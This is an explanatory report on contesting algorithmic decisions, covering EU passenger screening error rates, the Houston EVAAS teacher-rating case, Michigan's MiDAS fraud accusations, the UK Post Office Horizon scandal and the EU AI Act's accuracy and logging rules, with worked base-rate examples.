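The judges had a strong reason to insist on human review. They noted that in 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five out of six people the software flagged were incorrect matches. According to the European Commission figures behind this claim, the software flagged 0.25% of passengers in 2018 and reviewers passed on 0.04%, rejecting about 84% of the matches. In 2019 it flagged 0.59% and they passed on 0.11%, rejecting about 81%. "At least five out of six", or 83%, is therefore slightly too high for 2019, but the difference doesn't affect the argument for human review.

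Software with a low error rate can produce such a result. Out of a million passengers in 2019, it flagged 5,900, of whom reviewers confirmed 1,100 and rejected 4,800. If the reviewers were always right and the software missed nobody, the base rate of people worth passing on was 0.11%, and the software wrongly flagged 4,800 of the other 998,900 passengers, a false positive rate of 0.48%. Because so few passengers were worth passing on, even this low rate produced more than four false matches for every correct one.

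As with Amsterdam's flags, the share of matches that are wrong depends heavily on the base rate. The table keeps the false positive rate at 0.48%, assumes that the software misses nobody, and changes only the base rate.

| Relevant people per million passengers | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 4,320 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,752 | 32% |
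| 1,100 (as in 2019) | 1,100 | about 4,800 | 81% |
| 10 | 10 | about 4,800 | 99.8% |

The last row is probably closest to a search for terrorists alone. For even half of the matches to be correct at that base rate, the software could wrongly flag only ten passengers in a million. It wrongly flagged 480 times as many. To support a claim that the false positive rate is below ten in a million, a vendor would have to test the software on about 300,000 innocent passengers without a single wrong match.

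These calculations overstate the system's accuracy. Reviewers pass a case on when they see grounds for suspicion, which is much less than proof, so some of the 1,100 were surely innocent. If reviewers mistakenly confirmed 5% of the wrong matches, about 250 of the 1,100 would be wrong. Nobody reviewed the passengers whom the software didn't flag, so the figures also don't show how many criminals it missed.

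The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2021), a body of national data protection authorities, applied the 2019 percentages to the 924 million passengers on international flights in the EU in 2018. It estimated that about 5.5 million people would be flagged in a year, of whom reviewers would clear 4.4 million and pass on about a million. The estimate is rough, because airlines may not have handed over data for every flight and frequent flyers count more than once. It implies about 15,000 reviews a day, and reviewers with that workload may start to approve whatever the software suggests.

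Many of the errors came from matching passengers by name. The EDPB points out that booking data often lack a date of birth, so the software matches an innocent passenger with a wanted person of the same name. Machine learning did not cause these errors, and banning it does not reduce the number of wrong matches. But a reviewer who knows that a match is based on a name can look for a birth date or a passport number. If a neural network had flagged the same passenger because of some combination of route, payment and luggage, the reviewer would not know which fact to check.

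### The French rule on self-revising algorithms

France's Constitutional Council had reached a similar conclusion in 2018, when it reviewed a law that let public authorities make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. Opponents argued that a self-learning algorithm would in effect write its own rules, so officials would no longer know the basis of their decisions. The Council upheld the law but required authorities to control the algorithm and its development well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. Authorities therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval.

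The French rule is narrower than the CJEU's because it covers only decisions that an algorithm makes alone. A French official who makes the final decision may consult a self-learning system, whereas passenger screening units may not use one even though a person reviews every match. But the French rule is stricter about secrecy, because an authority may not rely on an algorithm alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret. In a case like CK's, by contrast, the company can keep using the secret formula while a court decides how much of it she may see.

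The Council also treated control as a matter of procedure. If officials retrain a model every month and approve each version before use, the model doesn't revise its own rules without their approval. But they must also be able to explain the model in detail, and approving a neural network with millions of parameters doesn't enable them to do that. An authority that followed the Council's reasoning would have to use a readable model or leave the decision to a person.

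### Requiring an explanation or banning the model

Under a duty to explain, a company can use any model it likes, and authorities test its explanations afterwards, one complaint at a time. CK's case was still in court in 2025, six years after an Austrian court ruled against the agency. The duty is also vague because "meaningful" has no measurable threshold. A company can satisfy a layperson with an explanation that is clear and plausible but wrong. Authorities could make the duty much firmer by requiring counterfactuals and running the company's model to check them.

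A ban on self-revising systems is easier to enforce. Before a passenger unit switches on its software, an inspector can check that there is a list of criteria and a named person who approved the last change. The ban is therefore a partial specification that somebody can verify, though it covers how people control the system, not how often the system is right.

A ban may keep a better system from ever being used. If a learned model produced half as many wrong matches, about 2.2 million fewer people a year would face a review, going by the EDPB's estimate. The CJEU did not weigh that possibility. Its ban is still reasonable for passenger screening, because people rarely learn that the software has flagged them and so cannot correct a mistake. A customer refused credit knows about the refusal, and an explanation can help her find a wrong entry in her file.

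In September 2025, the Austrian authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on a complainant's score for automated decisions without his consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. A better explanation would therefore not have been enough to make his score lawful. noyb, which initiated the complaint, reports that the agency had also failed in its transparency duties.

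## Teachers and benefit claimants: what people need to contest a computed decision

A good explanation may show a customer that her credit file contains somebody else's unpaid bill, but she also needs a person who will look at her evidence and correct the score. Teachers in Houston had a legal right to a full hearing before dismissal, yet none could check the computed rating that counted against them. Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of benefit fraud, and many could not appeal in time because the state had not properly notified them.

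### How Houston scored its teachers

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by a *value-added model*, a statistical estimate of how much a teacher contributed to pupils' progress in standardised tests. The district licensed the model, EVAAS, from the software company SAS. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) explains that EVAAS compares the average growth in test scores of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference tends to vary by chance. Teachers with a result of 2 or more received the rating "well above", and those with a result under −2 received "well below".

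In a much simplified version, suppose a teacher's 25 pupils gain 5 points on average, the state average is 10, and the standard error is 2. Her index is (5 − 10)/2 = −2.5, which is rated "well below". Suppose somebody had entered one pupil's gain as −20 when it was really 10. Correcting that entry raises the class average to 6.2 and the index to −1.9, so her rating improves to "below". Even if 1,000 teachers were all exactly average, about 23 of them would score under −2 by chance.

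Test results made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Over the next few years, 20% to 25% of those teachers left each year.

SAS kept its equations and code secret, even from the district, which admitted that it never checked the teacher scores it received. Teachers got a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them, but not all the test scores used in the calculation, which included those of other teachers' pupils across the state. The union's expert had far more access to the code than any teacher and still could not reproduce the teacher scores.

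A teacher who found a mistake could not get it corrected promptly. The district told teachers that changing one teacher's data would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's ratings. Judge Stephen Smith called this a "house-of-cards fragility". Since each score depended on the others, a teacher needed the data behind all of them to verify her own.

### What the court decided

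The Houston Federation of Teachers sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017). The US Constitution bars a state from taking a person's property without due process of law, and a teacher's current contract counts as property. Earlier rulings required a school district to give the reason for a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. Texas law also let teachers question witnesses and present evidence. Judge Smith found that these rights were not enough when the decisive evidence was a number that nobody at the hearing could check.

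Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over positive drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so they could not have them retested. The appeals court overturned the dismissals even though the controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director. The Houston district objected that due process could not force SAS to publish its trade secrets. Smith agreed that SAS could keep its secrets, but concluded that the district could not base dismissals on them.

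Smith refused the district's request to dispose of the due process claim without a trial, and the two sides settled in October 2017. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores, set up a panel with teachers to advise on appraisals, and pay $237,000 in legal costs.

Smith rejected the union's three other claims. The union argued that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching, but the legal test is very lenient, and one of the union's own experts had accepted that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results. Smith wrote that governments may use "blunt tools". He also found that the system was not unconstitutionally vague, because teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score. The union also alleged that supervisors had to align their classroom ratings with the scores, but Smith did not consider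 this unequal treatment that the Constitution forbids.

Smith's judgment separates verification from validation, though not in those words. He defined an accurate score as one that SAS had calculated correctly, by its own method and from the right data, and teachers were entitled to check that. The court largely deferred to the district on whether the score measured good teaching. A good teacher who got a low score from error-free data would therefore have had little to contest.

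Smith also cited a Tennessee ruling that accepted scores at a 68% confidence level because civil courts decide cases on a probability of 51%. This confuses the confidence level with the probability that a flagged teacher is truly weak, which also depends on the base rate, as with Amsterdam's flags. If 50 of 1,000 teachers are weak and the rest are average, about 150 average teachers will score below −1, the cut-off for 68% confidence, by chance. At most a quarter of the flagged teachers are then weak.

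### Michigan's fraud accusations

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS decide by itself whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. Unlike EVAAS, which estimated its scores statistically from test data, MiDAS applied fixed rules. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) cites research finding that many public systems labelled "intelligent" are also simple models with handwritten rules.

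Some of the accusations arose from a rule meant to find people who had worked while claiming benefits. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the agency averaged them over all 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. Her $6,500 averages $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden earnings in all eight weeks of her claim. A program that applies this rule exactly as written passes verification but fails validation, because the rule flags people who hid nothing. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

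MiDAS and the agency's staff flagged 53,633 cases in that period. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The 93% is the share of reviewed accusations that were wrong, not the share of all claims that the agency misjudged. Penalties were severe. Raji and colleagues mention Brian Russell, a falsely accused man who had to file for bankruptcy and waited two years for the state to clear him.

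Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. But Michigan's auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. MiDAS also searched claims from the six years before its launch, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*. Someone accused over an old claim may have moved house or thrown away the payslips that would have cleared her.

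The burden of proof mattered just as much. At first the agency treated an average as sufficient evidence of fraud, so the claimant had to show which weeks she had worked. When it reviewed these cases, it withdrew the accusation unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency admitted that it often struggled to get these breakdowns from employers, and a former employee is unlikely to have found it easier.

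MiDAS would have done much less harm, even with the same faulty rule, if each flag had started an inquiry instead of a penalty. In February 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reached an agreement in one lawsuit, promising to make its forms clearer and not to collect money while an appeal was pending. By August it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

A separate class action for damages, filed in 2015, took longer. In July 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could seek damages for violations of their state constitutional rights, and the state settled for $20 million that autumn. The state also hired the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS for $78 million, according to Bridge Michigan.

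### The steps of contesting a decision

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (Hirsbrunner and Kleemann, 2025) reviews attempts to list what a workable challenge needs. In one model, by Lyons and colleagues, the decision is followed by notice, an explanation, a way to object and a review. An organisation must also decide in advance what people can contest, who may contest it, who is accountable and what kind of review applies. The Houston and Michigan cases suggest that people also need access to the data and enough time, and that similar cases need to be corrected too.

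| Step | What an inspector can check | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The person received the decision and instructions for contesting it | Accused people in Michigan could not appeal in time |
| Data | She can see the facts used and dispute them | Houston's teachers lacked the test scores behind their ratings |
| Reasons | They are specific enough to reveal an error | Teachers got only a general description of the method |
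| Time | The deadline runs from actual notice, and penalties wait for the outcome | Some wrongly accused people paid penalties before the state cleared them |
| A reviewer with power | The reviewer can examine the evidence and change the result | Houston would not recalculate a single teacher's score |
| Similar cases | The organisation looks for the same error elsewhere | Thousands of people in Michigan waited for a general review |

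Most of these checks need no access to the model's parameters. An inspector can sample 300 case files and count how many contain proof of delivery, just as a tester counts wrong outputs. The stated reasons are harder to check, because an explanation can be specific and still misrepresent the model.

Hirsbrunner and Kleemann also present Kaminski and Urban's distinction between contestation rules, which fix details such as deadlines in advance, and contestation standards, which grant a right to contest and leave the details to later decision-makers. Rules are easier to enforce, but no Texas legislator had foreseen secret value-added scores. The teachers won their point, after three years of litigation, because the due process standard was broad enough to cover such scores.

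Some researchers want people to be able to object earlier, while developers are still choosing the data and design. Amsterdam's welfare recipients did this through their Participation Council, which persuaded the city to drop some of Smart Check's inputs but not to cancel the project. Other researchers would require the operator to prove that a contested decision was fair, instead of requiring the affected person to prove it was unfair. This would help most where the operator holds all the records, as in Michigan.

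### How many errors appeals correct

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and 500 of them are wrong. If 10% of the people affected by those errors appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, the agency corrects 40 errors and 460 stand. The share of errors corrected is the appeal rate multiplied by the success rate, here 8%. Perfect reviewers would raise the number of corrections only to 50, while tripling the appeal rate through better notices would raise it to 120.

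Appeals can also introduce errors. If 5% of the 9,500 people with correct decisions appeal as well, and one in ten of them wins, the agency wrongly reverses about 48 decisions and ends up with more errors than before. The law professor Aziz Huq raises this possibility in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, with the example of wealthy parents who contest exam grades that were rightly low.

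Huq's other objection is that rich and poor people may appeal at different rates. Suppose the 500 errors fall equally on both groups, and 20% of the rich appeal but only 5% of the poor. At the same success rate, 40 rich people and 10 poor people get a correction, so a system that erred equally often for both groups leaves more of the poor with uncorrected errors.

Huq therefore prefers a right to a well-calibrated system, which a mandatory audit or an ombudsman would enforce. The auditor or ombudsman would ask how often the system is wrong, whom its errors affect, and whether its designers could have done better with the technology available. A random sample of 400 of the 10,000 decisions would contain about 20 errors, enough to place the error rate between roughly 3% and 8%. Appeals can't provide such an estimate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample.

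A general review can also correct many cases at once. In one group of Michigan cases, 72% of the reversals were due to wage averaging. If 72% of the 500 errors in the example had a single cause, a review that found it and reopened every affected case would correct 360. Individual appeals, at the rates given earlier, would then correct about 11 of the remaining 140.

But an audit that finds 20 errors in a sample does not identify the other 480 people. Some errors affect only one person, such as a teacher whose list includes the wrong pupil, and that person may be the only one who can recognise them. Appeals can also reveal problems with the whole system before anyone commissions an audit. When 92% of contested fraud findings are overturned, as they were in Michigan, an agency has good reason to suspect its system. Huq is right that individual appeals leave most errors in place, but the better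 response is to keep appeals and require the agency to search for similar cases whenever one succeeds.

### How well human reviewers catch errors

Huq also doubts that human reviewers improve on a machine's decisions. He cites a large body of research going back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl compared statistical formulas with clinicians' judgement in predicting outcomes. Huq reads this research as showing that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. That is a reason not to let a loan officer overrule a credit model on a hunch about the same application. It is much weaker evidence against review by someone who receives new facts, such as a weekly payslip that contradicts an average.

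According to Huq, about 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS made alone in Michigan were false, compared with about 44% of those in which staff took part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure what the staff contributed, and 44% is still a terrible error rate. The 72% of reversals due to wage averaging came from cases with some human involvement, so staff either applied the faulty rule themselves or failed to question it.

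Experiments have found a further problem, known as automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those participants missed events that the aid failed to report, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

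By contrast, the staff who reviewed flagged airline passengers rejected most of the matches, and a birth date or passport number could give them evidence independent of the software's output. A reviewer who sees only a score and a recommendation has no such evidence. An organisation can test its reviewers by adding cases with known errors to their work and counting how many they catch. If they catch none of 50, the 95% upper bound on their detection rate is about 6%, so their approval is very weak evidence that a decision is correct.

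### The presumption that computers work properly

English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025), which makes its output harder to contest. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the party relying on a computer record to show that the computer had worked properly. Its repeal in effect moved the burden to the defendant.

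The danger became clear in the Post Office scandal. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, showed shortfalls at local branches, and courts convicted the subpostmasters who ran them of theft and similar offences. There were reportedly more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015 (Mayer Brown, 2025). The Post Office did not disclose bugs it knew about, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. In 2019 the High Court found Horizon had been unreliable, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal began overturning large numbers of convictions.

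People disagree about how much the presumption contributed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. DIGIT reports that the government blames deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence. The presumption could still have had a large indirect effect. If the prosecution doesn't have to show that its software works, the defendant has to find the fault, even though only the prosecution has the error records.

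The presumption also does not account for the base-rate problem from passenger screening. If software errors and theft each cause a shortfall in only one of every 10,000 monthly balances, half of the shortfalls that reach a court are false.

Parliament considered abolishing the presumption in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment that would admit computer evidence only if nobody challenges it, nobody reasonably could, or the court is satisfied that it is reliable. Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister, Baroness Levitt, describing stricter rules in France, Germany and India. France, for example, requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. Levitt preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, and Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment. Arbuthnot was willing to let Levitt try this but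 said it left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how defendants were supposed to challenge a system without proper access to it.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show why reform is difficult. Members warned of "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer had worked correctly, since so many cases now involve computer records. They approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. The rules are meant to improve compliance with existing law, including section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, which requires proof that information supplied by a person was accurate if a machine's output depends on it. Section 129 does not change the presumption that the machine itself worked correctly, so it would not have exposed a fault inside Horizon. The bill became law that month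 without Chakrabarti's amendment.

Chakrabarti's approach would avoid much of the burden that the committee fears, because a court would examine reliability only after a reasonable challenge. It would also suit learned models better than the presumption does. Unlike Horizon, whose bugs were malfunctions, a face recognition model can match the wrong person while operating exactly as its developers intended. A court therefore needs to know how often the model's matches are wrong under conditions like those of the case, and whether the defence can test that figure.

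## The EU AI Act's high-risk rules: documents, logs and undefined accuracy

Defendants and benefit claimants usually start looking for evidence about a system after it has harmed them. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies to prepare much of that evidence before they sell a system. Its most detailed rules apply to *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples, including software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates creditworthiness, and safety components in robot-assisted surgery. Companies must assess the risks of these systems, keep records and declare how accurate the systems are, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy.

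### How a high-risk system becomes lawful

When a credit agency sells a scoring model to lenders, the agency is the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and each lender is a *deployer*, which uses it. Articles 9 to 15 set out the requirements, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows their wording after changes in July 2026.

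Under Article 9, the agency must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them as far as is technically feasible, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. Before selling the model, the agency must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Conformity under the Act is therefore partly statistical. A provider must set the thresholds before seeing the results, but it can choose what they are.

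Article 10 requires the agency to manage where its data come from, how people labelled them, and what it assumes they measure. In Amsterdam, this duty would have forced the city to decide whether "investigation worthy" meant fraud or merely suspicion. Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, which smaller companies may supply in a simplified form. Article 13 requires instructions for lenders that state how accurate the model is, what could make it less accurate and, "when appropriate", how it performs for particular groups.

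Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Staff must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and the provider must help them stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. An inspector can easily check that an override button exists, but checking whether staff notice errors takes a test with planted mistakes.

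The last step is conformity assessment. Under Article 43, providers of most systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III), including credit scoring and recruitment, assess their own systems. Providers of biometric systems may do so only if they follow approved European standards or specifications. Otherwise, an outside body must assess the system. Products such as medical devices go through the procedures in their own safety laws. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites the legal scholar Ebers, who argues that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny.

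A provider needs a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", a change that it did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. If the agency's first assessment covers monthly retraining, the agency may never need a second one, even though each retrained model has its own failure rate.

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. They argue that manual checks will also be too slow, because a system is likely to have changed by the time the inspectors finish. They propose software that continually checks compliance and repairs faults. Such software could quickly detect a missing document, but it could not determine whether an error rate is acceptable unless someone had set a limit.

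### From "free of errors" to "the best extent possible"

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 required training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Taken literally, this was more than any provider of a large dataset could show. Suppose the agency has records of a million loans, and a reviewer checks 3,000 at random and finds no mistakes. By the bound for a clean record, fewer than 0.1% of the records are wrong, which still allows almost 1,000 errors. The reviewer could rule out errors only by checking all million records, and even that wouldn't settle labels that depend on someone's judgement. A model trained on error-free records could still make mistakes, because the records don't determine who will repay.

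The final text requires relevant and "sufficiently representative" data. It allows mistakes and gaps as long as the provider has avoided them "to the best extent possible", given the system's purpose. This turns a requirement about the data into one about the provider's effort. An inspector can ask what the agency did to find mistakes and whether it could have done more. But two agencies that tried equally hard might both comply, even if one had errors in 0.1% of its records and the other in 5%.

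*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) calls "sufficiently representative" meaningless for test data unless somebody draws the data at random, from a well-defined population, after training the model. The paper criticises a draft of the Act, but the final Article 10 doesn't mention random sampling either. If agency staff draw 10,000 loans by lot, they can use the binomial bound to turn the result into a failure rate with a confidence level, but no formula can do this if they pick loans that look typical to them.

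### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It sets no failure rate, sample size or confidence level. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics they used, and the Commission must "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

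The article's other requirements are similarly open-ended. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and providers may use backups to achieve this. Systems must also withstand attacks such as poisoned training data or inputs designed to cause mistakes. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs shape its later inputs. This could happen if a lender's system refuses most applicants from one district, because the lender never learns how many of them would have repaid.

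Article 8 gives "appropriate" some meaning by tying compliance to the intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. An authority could therefore object to an agency that declares 80% accuracy when its competitors reach 94% on similar applicants. But the comparison works only if everyone uses the same metric on the same kind of people. If 94% of applicants repay, a program that approves everybody is also 94% accurate. The requirement to perform "consistently" is also vague, because the Act doesn't specify how far accuracy may fall in a recession before the requirement is violated.

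In practice, inspectors may end up checking documents instead of performance. In its guide *Article 15*, the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS turns the article into yes/no questions, such as whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits. A provider whose model is wrong 40% of the time could truthfully answer yes. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds legal shortcomings in the article's provisions on both.

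The drafters had a good reason not to set a general figure in the Act. One failure rate could not sensibly apply to both exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery, and even for a single use, the limit depends on which errors count. But that doesn't explain why a provider should be able to choose its own figure without publicly justifying it.

### What a log must contain and how long it lasts

Article 12 is more concrete and requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, help providers monitor the system after sale, and help deployers monitor it during use.

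The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Article 12* lists them as the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A log with only these contents would omit the input data from searches that found no match, so an auditor could count false matches but not the wanted people the system missed.

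For other systems, the provider decides which events are relevant. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* suggests recording inputs, outputs, timestamps, expected outputs and users' changes, and defining who may read the logs. An entry for the applicant with 42 points in the earlier scoring example might look like this.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,213 |
| Time of output | 14 March 2028, 10:42:07 |
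| Model and settings | Version 3.2; accept at 60 points or more |
| Inputs | Moved recently: yes; missed a bill: yes; low income: yes |
| Source of the missed bill | Payment database, read at 10:42:05 |
| Output | 42 points, "refuse" |
| Human review | Employee 117 opened the case at 10:44:10 and confirmed the refusal at 10:44:19 |
| Fingerprint of entry 48,212 | 77ab03… |

Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs under their control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

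Six months is short compared with the disputes in earlier sections. CK's case was still in court six years after an Austrian court ruled in her favour, and Michigan accused people over claims up to six years old. Six months is also too short to measure many kinds of error. An employer may need a year to learn whether a new employee is any good, and by then the provider may have deleted the log of the hiring tool's prediction. An authority could argue that an "appropriate" period is longer in such cases, but providers have a reason to resist, because data protection law generally forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary.

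### What an investigator can learn from a log

The sample entry shows that version 3.2 gave this applicant 42 points at 10:42, and that an employee confirmed the refusal nine seconds after opening the case. It doesn't show whether the missed bill was hers, but the nine-second gap suggests that the employee never checked.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs usually record technical events such as inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, which is not enough where people and AI systems work together. Many serious failures happen because nobody knows who is responsible for a check, or because the responsible person doesn't do it. Without the review times, the sample log would show only that a human had approved the refusal, which would look like proper oversight.

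A log is much more useful if the investigator can replay the decision by running the recorded version on the recorded inputs and checking whether the output matches. Replay requires the exact parameters, the code that prepared the inputs, the settings, and any outside data as they were at the time, including the payment database, which may have changed since March. Replaying a model that samples its text also requires the same random numbers, and different processors may round differently, which could change the decision for a score very close to 60. If the agency has deleted version 3.2, the investigator can't replay the decision from the log alone.

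The investigator can also replay the decision without the missed bill. This applicant's score stays at 42, so even if the bill belonged to somebody else, that error did not cause the refusal.

An agency facing a lawsuit might be tempted to edit its log. To make edits detectable, engineers use a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short string, its fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find a second text with the same fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

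fingerprint of entry i = H(entry i, fingerprint of entry i − 1)

If someone later changes "refuse" to "accept" in entry 48,213, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 48,214. The agency could recalculate all the later fingerprints to hide the change, but a regulator who already holds one of them could detect the mismatch. Depositing one fingerprint a day with the regulator is enough to expose later changes to any entry up to that day.

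These fingerprints show only that nobody has altered the entries since the deposit. They don't reveal entries that were already false or decisions that the system never logged. To find missing decisions, an investigator needs independent records. If a lender has sent 10,000 refusal letters but the log contains 9,940 refusals, 60 are missing. Verifying information from untrusted sources without direct access to the system is an open problem, according to Marino and Lane.

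### Standards and the postponed deadline

Much of the missing detail could come from harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that companies can follow to show that they comply with EU law. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to develop them for the AI Act, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) noted in December that all ongoing projects were confidential. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, still refers to organisations "tasked with developing" the standards, which suggests that the work was not finished.

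The EU postponed these duties through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, a week before most of them were due to apply. The National Law Review reports that the date for systems in the sensitive uses of Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act therefore doesn't oblige the credit agency to keep logs or declare its model's accuracy until then. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* gives the new date for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery as 2 August 2028. The amendment did not add a failure rate to Article 15.

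In July 2025, a non-governmental organisation complained that the Commission was not doing enough to make standard-setting transparent, inclusive and accountable. During her inquiry, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked how the Commission would review the standards, and whether it would replace deficient ones with its own "common specifications". She found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, which is summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and meaningfully reviews their standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to press them for more transparent procedures and suggested how.

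How much confidentiality matters depends on what the standards contain. If a standard only describes how to measure accuracy, experts can judge it once it is published. But if it sets an acceptable error rate for credit scores, it determines how many people may receive a wrong score, and the public should be able to follow that decision before it is final.

### Proposals for adding numbers

In 2023, Nessler and colleagues complained that the draft Act demanded a huge volume of documents but no testable quality. They proposed that every conformity assessment include a precise definition of where the system will operate, a minimum performance level derived from the risks, and a test on independent random samples.

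Nobody can write down a probability for every possible input, so one proposal is to define the operating conditions by describing how to collect one random case. For a medical system, the description would cover the X-ray machine, the positioning of the patient and the kinds of patients. It has to be clear enough that independent experts understand it the same way.

They also reject fixed test sets for certification, because information about the test cases leaks into development. For example, suppose a company tries 100 versions of a model on the same 1,000 cases, each version has a true failure rate of 5%, and their errors are unrelated. The best version will typically fail on about 34 cases. Taken alone, that result would suggest with 95% confidence that the version's failure rate is below 5%, but the company has only picked the luckiest of 100 equally reliable versions. Doms worked for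 TÜV Austria, a certification company that could profit from mandatory tests, but the statistical argument is sound.

Levy and Perl's framework, from April 2026, leaves the political decision to a public authority, which sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. Testers then use a method called RoMA to estimate the model's failure rate without access to its inner workings. Aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours for flight controls inspired the framework.

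RoMA starts from one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the model's highest confidence in a wrong label. It checks whether these values follow a normal distribution, transforming them if necessary, and then calculates how often confidence in a wrong label would exceed a chosen threshold. Suppose 1,000 copies give an average of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold is then six standard deviations above the average, and a normally distributed value exceeds that about once in a billion cases.

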